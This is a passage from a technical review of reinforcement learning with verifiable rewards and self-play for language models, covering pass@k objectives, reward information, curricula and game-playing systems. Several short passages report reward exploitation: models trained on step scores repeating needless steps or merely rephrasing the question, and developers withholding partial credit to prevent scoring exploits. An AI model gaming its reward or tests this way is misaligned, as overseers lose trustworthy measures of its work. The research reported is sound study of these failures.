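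Other ways of using trees in training have also brought small gains. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that branching answers reach a correct solution with fewer tokens than separate answers, because the branches share a beginning. Under a fixed budget, branching at random points solved 10.0% of problems, branching at the most uncertain tokens solved 12.0%, and branching at the start of the most uncertain sentences solved 17.3%. Uncertain tokens tend to cluster, so branching at them repeatedly explores the same small part of the answer.

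Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and measured the share of problems it solved in 8 or 64 tries, averaged over five test sets. The base model scored 51.2%, GRPO 58.3%, an earlier tree method called TreeRL 56.7%, and their own tree method 60.4%. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) reports that on school mathematics TreeRL beat GRPO with 8 answers per question, 65.5% to 64.1%, but lost to GRPO with 64 answers, which scored 66.2%. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes search inside the training loop as a largely open research area.

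### Giving rare successes more weight

A less compute-intensive approach is to keep ordinary sampling and learn more from the successes it finds. Yu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on easy, medium or hard problems, using 4, 8 or 16 answers per question. More answers per question raised pass@256 on hard problems but lowered it on easy ones, because training reinforced solutions the model could already produce.

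Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p, the chance of solving each problem. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 is then worth far more than going from 0.001 to 0.002. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) maximizes the average of log p instead, so that doubling a small chance is worth as much as doubling a large one. The logarithm can be written as a series:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

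Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, raising log p raises pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. With N answers per question, MaxRL can include about the first N terms, so a larger N brings training closer to the full objective.

In practice, this takes a one-line change to GRPO. The advantage of answer i becomes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (mean of the group's rewards)

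GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. For a group of 16 answers, the two rules give:

| Correct answers in the group | GRPO: each correct / each wrong | MaxRL: each correct / each wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +15 / −1 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.07 / −1 |

When only one answer to a question is correct, MaxRL reinforces it about four times as strongly as GRPO does. When only one answer to an easy problem is wrong, MaxRL adjusts less than GRPO. Neither method learns from a question when every answer is wrong.

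MaxRL did much better on the mazes, solving 84.4% on the first attempt and 94.3% within 256 attempts. In another experiment, a language model with 360 million parameters was trained for about 50 passes over the same school mathematics problems. MaxRL's pass@1 was 33.2%, against 29.3% for GRPO, and its pass@1024 was 83.4%, against 48.8%. Two larger Qwen3 models were each tested on four sets of mathematics problems, and MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the base model's and GRPO's in seven of the eight cases.

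The researchers tested for discovery by sampling 4,096 answers per problem from three versions of Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The base model and the GRPO version each solved 23, and MaxRL solved 27. MaxRL solved every problem that either of the others solved, plus three that neither did.

Those three problems alone are weak evidence that MaxRL did more than sharpen. On them, MaxRL got 15 correct answers in 12,288 attempts, and random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would produce about 12. The paper also reports that the 15 answers had high perplexity under the base model (it gave them low probability), while the base model's own wrong answers did not. But a model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, and a lucky guess at the end of an odd argument would have high perplexity too. The gains in coverage across many test sets are better evidence.

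### Setting the degree of sharpening

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what a model should converge to if training maximizes pass@k minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. For ordinary training, where k is 1, the odds of a correct answer rise by the familiar factor exp(1/β). For larger k the formula is the same, but each problem gets its own penalty strength in place of β:

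β_eff = β / (k · (1 − p*)^(k−1))

Here p* is the chance of solving the problem under the best policy. On an easy problem, 1 − p* is small, so the penalty is strong and training has little effect. On a hard problem, the penalty is weak. The value of p* follows from an equation that also contains the base model's success rate p:

k · (1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · log[ p*(1 − p) / (p(1 − p*)) ]

Solving it with β = 0.25 gives these values of p*:

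| Base model's success rate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With k = 1, training makes success on the easy problem nearly certain and leaves it at 5% on the hard one. With k = 4, training raises success on the hard problem to 28% but makes success on the easy one less reliable. So k sets how much the model sharpens. But the formula does not reward using different methods on the same problem, because it keeps correct answers in the same proportions as in the base model.

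Keeping β fixed and multiplying each problem's reward by k(1 − p*)^(k−1) gives the same result. In the example with k = 4, a correct answer to the hard problem would get a reward of about 1.5, and a correct answer to the easiest one about 0.16. Matrenok and colleagues estimate p once before training, by sampling the base model, and calculate the multipliers from it. Training then needs only one new answer per question. In their tests, this method matched PKPO, which optimizes pass@k directly and needs at least k new answers per question.

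They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME, which took place after both models came out. With k = 1, the gains were largest for a few attempts and shrank with more attempts. With k = 2 or 4, the models usually gained less at the first attempt but overtook the k = 1 versions given more attempts. Programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, showed the same trade-off. MaxRL, by contrast, mostly matched or beat GRPO at the first attempt as well.

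Matrenok and colleagues caution that better scores over many attempts do not prove that a model has found strategies outside the base model's range. Their formula raises the probability of answers the base model can already write.

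## Does a pass-or-fail reward carry enough information?

A pass-or-fail reward carries enough information when a model succeeds about half the time, and almost none when it hardly ever succeeds. AlphaGo Zero learned from a single signal per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so sparse reward alone can't explain why language models mostly sharpen. But self-play kept the result of each game uncertain, and search and the value network turned that result into a target for every move, while RLVR usually has neither advantage.

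### Why one result per game was enough in Go

The information in a result depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. If the chance of success is p, an average result carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A player who wins half its games gets 1 bit per game. A player who wins one game in 1,000 gets about 0.011 bits, because nearly every result is a loss that anyone could have predicted.

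AlphaGo Zero got close to 1 bit per game throughout training because the same network played both sides. As the network improved, so did its opponent, and nobody had to set the difficulty. *Learning to Play* describes this as a curriculum, meaning training examples ordered from easy to hard. The first opponent is as weak as the learner, and later opponents get stronger in small steps.

Game results were still a small part of what the network learned from. Its first three days of self-play produced at most 4.9 million bits of information about wins and losses. In that time, Silver and colleagues trained it on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 examples for every game. Each example included the search's move probabilities, which don't depend on the game's result.

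Playing an equal opponent wasn't enough to produce large gains without those targets. AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage also used copies of the network as opponents, but it gained only a few hundred Elo points.

Search isn't the only way to get a target for every move. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero that never searches. Its network estimates the expected result of each move. Leaving out a bonus for varied play, the training target for a move is

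target = r − V(next position)

Here r is the reward if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise, and V is the network's estimate of the next position's value to the opponent. The game's result first corrects the estimate for the last move, then the one before it, and so on back through the game. A random network's estimates are useless as targets, so Liu and Wang began by using the final result as the target for every move.

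QZero started from random play and reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven GPUs. This suggests that an equal opponent and a learned value for every move can produce strong play without search. But QZero's reward also grew with the winning margin, from about 5.4 for a half-point win to 8.4 for a win by 50.5 points, so the result isn't a pure test of win-or-loss rewards.

### What happens to problems the model almost never solves

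RLVR usually trains on a fixed set of problems, and a hard problem doesn't get easier to suit the model. The effect on learning is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number θ, called a logit, which sets the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p. A success earns a reward of 1, and the gradient of its log probability is 1 − p. A failure earns 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. The expected gradient is therefore p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p does. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses the same quantity to measure how much a model can learn from a question.

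| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.2% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 57.0% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 7.7% | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.8% | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.08% | 0.0001 |

In the last row, about one group in 1,250 contains a success. The model learns nothing from the others because their rewards are identical. The training run in which Yue and colleagues tracked coverage made about 230 attempts at each problem, which would give a 2% chance of at least one success on a problem this hard. GRPO gives more weight to a lone success, but that doesn't make successes more frequent.

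A single success also gives a noisy signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the push towards success depends entirely on that one text, with no other successes to average over. The text may also be a lucky guess. On AIME problems, a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as a model that reasons its way to the answer once in 10,000.

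Groups without a success are common when a model is small or the problems are hard. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports a rate of 83% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on basic Python problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 training questions and found many that the model never answered correctly over long stretches of training.

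### How far a few bits can go

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply per token. Late in pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit for a whole answer, or 0.0001 bits per token for an answer of 10,000 tokens. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the maximum per token is about a million times lower than the pretraining figure.

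These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and reinforcement learning often works quickly despite them. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that language models can improve strongly in as few as ten training steps. It suggests this is because the few bits in the reward are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details of wording that don't matter to the task. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides a target for every token but works less well than a policy gradient.

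Making a rare solution nearly certain takes few bits of information: about 10 if it turns up once in 1,000 attempts, and 47 if once in 10^14. But each attempt at a problem with such a rare solution provides almost no information, because it is almost certain to fail. This would explain why RLVR quickly sharpens what a model can already do but rarely goes beyond that. The blog post also concludes that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning starts, and that developers achieve this through extra pretraining on similar material.

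### Learning puzzles the model had never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a richer reward can get a model past a success rate of zero. It introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA, one group of which is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory from two kinds of parts. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and a painter adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining.

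The main test used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the model has to write a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.025%.

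Sun and colleagues trained this model with GRPO in three ways, using 16 attempts per puzzle:

- With a reward only for passing every test case, training stalled, because no attempt earned anything.
- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of attempts were complete solutions.
- With the per-test reward as a warm-up, followed by the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

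The warm-up helped because failed programs can differ in how many tests they pass, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. Afterward, the model began to produce complete solutions, though rarely. At a rate of 0.01%, training with 768 attempts per step would produce one about every 13 steps. Since all the puzzles in the family call for a similar strategy, a success on one also helps with the others. This would work less well in a large collection of unrelated problems, where training rarely returns to any one hard problem, as Sun and colleagues point out.

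This is discovery in practical terms, since the starting model never solved these puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump "grokking" and attribute it to the model finding the key strategy, but the jump is weaker evidence of a moment of insight, because the one-number policy produces the same shape. That policy's success rate p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². If p starts at 0.1%, it is below 1% for 89% of the time it takes to reach 50%, and between 10% and 50% for only about 1% of that time.

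The jump also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles, and with the Qwen model on a puzzle family about matching repeated patterns. On that family, Qwen's performance collapsed when training continued long after the jump. The recipe failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the per-test score rose a little but the model never wrote a complete solution.

Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen earlier. Adding up to three recent successful answers to each group worked, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also helped, but made training less stable.

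### How far the new skill transferred

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside polygons. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers or several balls. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so they used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

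| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| A new kind of motion | near zero |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the harder or combined problems. The combined problems are the most impressive result, because the model had practised the two skills only separately. Sun and colleagues think it could solve them because a program can merge two pieces of simulation code without any new reasoning. Training made almost no difference on the new kind of motion, in which special starting conditions make the ball repeat its path exactly. So the model learned skills it could adjust and combine, but it did not come up with a different approach when the problem needed one.

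### Rewarding progress at each step

Test cases give partial credit for a finished program. A process reward gives credit for each step of an answer, much as a value network scores each position in a game. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the reward for a step as the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer:

A(step h) = Q(after step h) − Q(after step h − 1)

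Q is the chance that a second model, the prover, would finish the answer correctly from that point. Training adds these rewards to the usual reward for a correct final answer. A good step in a failed answer can then become more likely, which the final reward alone would not allow.

If the prover is the model in training, the expected update is the same as with the final reward alone. A prover that is too weak fails from every step, and one that is too strong succeeds from every step, so in both cases the success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues get a stronger prover by letting a model make K attempts and keeping the best, which changes its success rate from Q to 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a step raises Q from 0.2 to 0.4. With K = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 0.59 to 0.87, which gives a reward of 0.28. With K = 32, it rises from 0.9992 to almost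 exactly 1, which gives a reward of less than 0.001.

A network trained to predict these rewards supplied the reward for training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. For both sizes, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with a reward for the final answer only, and the smaller model reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

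The effect on coverage is more relevant here. Rewarding the 2-billion-parameter model only for final answers left its pass@64 lower than it was after learning only from written solutions. Training with step rewards raised pass@k for every k up to 128. When combined with a step-by-step search, the model trained with step rewards also solved many problems that the earlier version had failed in 256 attempts. The search accounts for part of that gain.

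### Adjusting the difficulty to the model

Another way to keep rewards informative is to hold the success rate near one half, as playing an equal opponent does. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by starting new attempts partway through earlier ones. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, new attempts continue from the opening of a successful one, which gives the model a head start. If six or seven succeed, new attempts continue from the opening of a failed one, which gives it a handicap. A controller adjusts the length of these openings to keep success near 50%.

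On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this method raised the best score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 27.4% to 29.5% and matched the ordinary method's best score in half the time. In a mathematics test, head starts and handicaps together made training 1.9 times as fast, while head starts alone made it only 1.1 times as fast. But the method discards groups in which every attempt fails, because it has no successful attempt to restart from. It therefore speeds up learning on problems the model can sometimes solve, but can't directly help it solve the others.

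*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that starting a model partway through a correct reference solution raised its average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.09 to as much as 0.79. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the supplied part of the solution throughout training to hold the success rate near 50%, then shortens it to nothing so that the final model works without help. The update reinforces only what the model writes after the supplied text. The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 hard problems it had not trained on.

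| | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| GRPO with adjusted openings | 48.2% | 56.3% |

All the trained models used the same amount of computation. Training with fixed-length openings reached only 36.2% on the first attempt, because the openings gave too much help as the model improved. Targets from about 40% to 60% worked nearly as well as 50%, but 12.5% and 87.5% were clearly worse.

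After training, the model needed only one attempt to solve about 17% of the problems it had failed in all 16 tries beforehand. Sixteen tries are too few to show that a problem was out of reach. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference solutions, so part of the gain may come from knowledge they supplied, although Yang's attempts to supply missing physics knowledge did not help on new problems.

Choosing suitable problems takes more than aiming for an average success rate of 50%. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a group of similar-looking questions can average 50% because half are trivial and half are impossible, in which case the model learns nothing from any of them. The kind of problem matters too. In an alternative to their warm-up, Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The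 model mastered HAS after training on the family about matching colour patterns, but not after training on the family about reading colours as binary numbers.

A curriculum of this kind also eventually ends, unlike play against an equal opponent. Once the openings have shrunk to nothing and the model reliably solves the original problems, the rewards stop being informative, and someone has to supply harder problems or the model has to write its own.

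### When partial credit misleads

A program can earn partial credit by passing some of its test cases, but a mathematics problem usually has only a final answer to check. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that scoring individual steps requires either human labels or a great deal of computation, and that dense rewards, which work well in games and robotics, have had limited success in improving language models' reasoning. Setlur and colleagues write that, before their own method, automatically generated step rewards had beaten final-answer rewards by only 1–2%. A newer option is to have another language model grade the reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that adding such a grade to the reward for a correct answer made GRPO learn in fewer steps.

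Partial credit also has to increase as the model gets closer to a real solution. In a Manufactoria puzzle, a factory that accepts every robot passes every test where the right result is "accept", but it is no closer to recognizing a pattern. Some models trained on step scores have learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step according to a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there, their models learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover could still solve the rephrased problem.

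Rewarding the change in Q avoids part of this problem. Over a whole answer, the changes add up to the final Q minus the initial one, so the model earns nothing by repeating a step that leaves Q unchanged. This protection depends on how accurate the estimates of Q are. In Go, the results of new games keep correcting the value network, but Setlur and colleagues kept their scoring network fixed while the model changed.

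Some developers don't give partial credit even when they could. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the developers of the programming model DeepCoder-14B rewarded a program only if it passed all of a problem's 15 most demanding tests, to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Sun and colleagues gave partial credit only during the warm-up. After that, a factory that passed most but not all of its tests earned no reward.

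## Can language models improve by playing against themselves?

Language models that train against copies of themselves typically score about ten points higher on reasoning and programming tests, but it is much less clear that this training goes beyond sharpening. In pass@k measurements of one such method, the trained model beat its starting model only at small k. An equal opponent keeps results informative, as in Go, but doesn't ensure that the winner is learning anything useful.

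### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent, and in a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the other's. If the game is also symmetric, a player with an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, including ones it never met in training.

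Training only against the latest copy may never reach a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock is replaced by one that always plays paper, then by scissors, then by rock again. Each new policy beats the last without being any better overall. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this cycle by training each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture approaches one third of each choice, which no strategy can beat on average.

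The guarantee applies to the long-run mixture of policies, not to the newest policy, and it assumes that each new policy is a best response. It also weakens when both players can gain. Two negotiating programs trained together might learn a private convention that settles every deal immediately. Each would be responding perfectly to the other, but neither could negotiate with a person. Even in a zero-sum game, the guarantee covers only that game. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, and more self-play can't improve them.

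### AlphaStar's league of opponents

StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so DeepMind tested several ways of choosing AlphaStar's training opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its earlier versions, averaged over training. A low figure means the agent forgot how to beat old strategies.

| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
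|---|---|---|
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Equal mixture of past versions | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Mixture favouring versions that beat the agent | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half current copy, half the favouring mixture | 1,540 | 71% |

The equal mixture has the convergence guarantee, but it produced the weakest agent within the budget, probably because that agent spent much of its training on opponents it could already beat. The agent that played its current copy learned quickly but tended to forget.

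DeepMind's full league added agents trained to find weaknesses. Main agents played themselves and past versions of every agent. Main exploiters played only the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. DeepMind reset both kinds of exploiter from time to time so they would try new strategies. In the smaller tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters then raised it to 1,824. The full league trained twelve agents and saved almost 900 versions of them.

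Late in training, the equilibrium mixture over all saved versions gave most of its weight to recent ones, so the league was probably not cycling through the same strategies. But the games against people on the public ladder didn't test whether someone could beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly and studying how it plays.

### Odd play that beats superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attacks on KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary program only to beat that copy. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

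The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the attackers blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several top Go programs.

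The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, and a high self-play rating is weak evidence of how well a player does against its worst-case opponent. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go players, although some researchers had argued that such cycles fade as players get stronger.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

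- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its self-play training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after a little more training a version of it won 91% of games using a new trick, and another won 56% even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, still won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, though only 4% at 4,096.
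- They trained a new Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer. An attacker won 78% of games against it.

Each defence stopped the attacks the program had trained against, but not variations that a human could easily handle. Since changing the network design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did.

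### Text games between copies of one model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a trading game. One model played both sides, and a prompt told it which player it was. On each turn, it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. Rewards came only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

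One side may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first, so the method keeps a running average b of the results for each game and side. After a game with result R, the update is

b ← α · b + (1 − α) · R

and every token that player wrote gets the advantage R − b, with α setting how slowly the average changes. Without separate averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

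After 400 steps of self-play training, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight reasoning tests, mostly mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5% as it learned to exploit the opponent's play, whereas in self-play the model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

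The model probably did not learn much new mathematics from tic-tac-toe. Before training, it won only 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%, so it was probably often failing to follow the rules or the answer format. After training, its average win rate across six games was 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model already averaged 57.6%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 already reasoned well before training and gained only 1.4 points on the reasoning tests. This pattern fits a model learning to use abilities it already had.

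Some contests between models train a skill that is useful in itself. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model learned to attack another with malicious instructions, and the defender's resistance on held-out tests rose fairly steadily as the two trained together.

### One copy writes problems and another solves them

Most self-play for language models has no board and no opponent in the usual sense. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write programming puzzles and solve them:

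1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new short program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice, to check that it works and always gives the same output.
3. The model, now as solver, sees part of the puzzle and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer. The solver earns 1 if it is right.
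5. The writer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always fails.

Apart from penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the two rewards add up to 1 for every puzzle that the solver sometimes solves. Without the exception for puzzles it never solves, the writer could win every time by writing impossible ones, which would be a good strategy in a zero-sum game but would teach the solver nothing.

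Other methods reward the writer most when the solver succeeds half the time, the rate at which a pass-or-fail reward carries the most information. The table compares these reward rules with the one from the bug-writing experiment described below, assuming the solver makes eight attempts.

| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero | Half-solved target | Bug-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
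| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Absolute Zero gives the puzzle writer the highest reward, on average, for puzzles that the solver solves about a quarter of the time. If the solver's true success rate is p, the writer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 0.26. Puzzles that the solver almost never solves earn less because they often go unsolved in all eight attempts, and the writer then gets nothing.

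The choice of rule seems to matter little. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) switched Absolute Zero to the half-solved target in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, final accuracy fell by 2%.

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model's average score from 40.2 to 50.4, with programming and mathematics tests weighted equally. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the training puzzles never covered. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, but Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size already scored 37.0.

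### Breaking and repairing real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to real code. Training started from a version of the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In one role, the model explores a software project, works out how to run its tests, creates a bug by removing code or undoing an old change, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. A program checks that the bug is real. In the other role, the model sees which tests ought to pass and has to repair the code. Failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

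Self-play raised the share of real bugs the model fixed in a single attempt by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same projects, with bug reports and tests from people, did worse throughout training.

The variations that Wei and colleagues tried suggest why their method worked. When they simply asked the model for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less. Training only on bugs saved from an earlier run also worked less well than writing new ones during training. Rewarding the bug writer according to the solver's success rate added almost nothing over rewarding it for any valid bug, perhaps because one noisy number gives little information about what made a bug hard. The benefit therefore seems to come more from a fresh supply of realistic problems than from competition between the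 two roles.

### Whether coverage grows

Sharpening alone could raise these scores, because they are averages. Chae and colleagues measured pass@k for Absolute Zero with 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on programming problems and the AIME. The trained models scored higher than the base models at small k and lower at large k, as in the tests by Yue and colleagues, though the drop at large k was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve coverage better than ordinary RLVR, possibly because the model keeps training on new problems, but it didn't widen coverage in these tests.

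The models' answers also became less random during training, but more slowly when Chae and colleagues stopped updating the model in its role as writer. The puzzles got harder over time and the solver's answers got longer, so the writer did produce something like a curriculum.

Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that Absolute Zero can't move beyond its base model, because its updates only reweight answers the model already writes. But a language model gives every answer some probability, and for very unlikely answers the argument only limits how much that probability can grow in each update. The more likely obstacle is that training never samples those answers.

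Coverage may also grow when the problems are rewritten from existing collections. Chae and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues, who used this method and reported gains at both small and large k.

### Where new knowledge could come from

A model can learn from its own problems because some problems are easier to write than to solve. Python can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is hard. The model writing the problem doesn't need to know how to recover them, because Python supplies the answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) center their position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, on this gap. They argue that language-model "self-play" is usually closer to a model writing its own curriculum than to self-play in the game-theory sense, since it isn't zero-sum and has no Nash equilibrium.

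They argue that how much a model can learn from a problem depends on the model as well as the problem. An easy problem contains nothing new to the model, and one far beyond its ability is indistinguishable from noise. As the model uses up what its present size and computation allow it to learn, it needs more of both, and eventually information from outside. They found that the amount the model could learn from Absolute Zero's three kinds of puzzle varied a lot from one round to the next.

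Wei and colleagues make a similar point about outside information. A person who could only experiment with Python would eventually understand the language thoroughly but would never learn what real software projects contain. This is why Wei and colleagues built their method on existing projects.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed people with no outside information beyond the rules of Go. This was possible because those rules completely determine which moves are good, so enough computation can uncover everything about the game. The rules of Python determine what a program does, but not which programs people need or how they describe a bug. Formal proof is closer to Go, since its rules determine whether a proof is correct.

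### Language models that play board games

Board games allow a more direct comparison because a language model can play the same games as AlphaZero. Reinforcement learning alone has worked poorly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) shows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model producing gibberish after chess training with sparse rewards. *ChessArena* (2025) taught two other 8-billion-parameter models chess from written discussions and recorded games before applying GRPO.

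Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, started from random weights instead. They took a 2.7-billion-parameter model of the kind used for text and trained it on chess, Connect Four and Hex positions in which existing game engines had scored the possible moves. The model learned to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate each one's value. With a tree search guided by these estimates, it reached grandmaster level in chess with roughly 100 to 1,000 simulations per move. They also trained the model to write out a search as text before choosing a move, and it played better when they gave it a larger search to write. But all its knowledge came from the engines' scores, not from playing itself.

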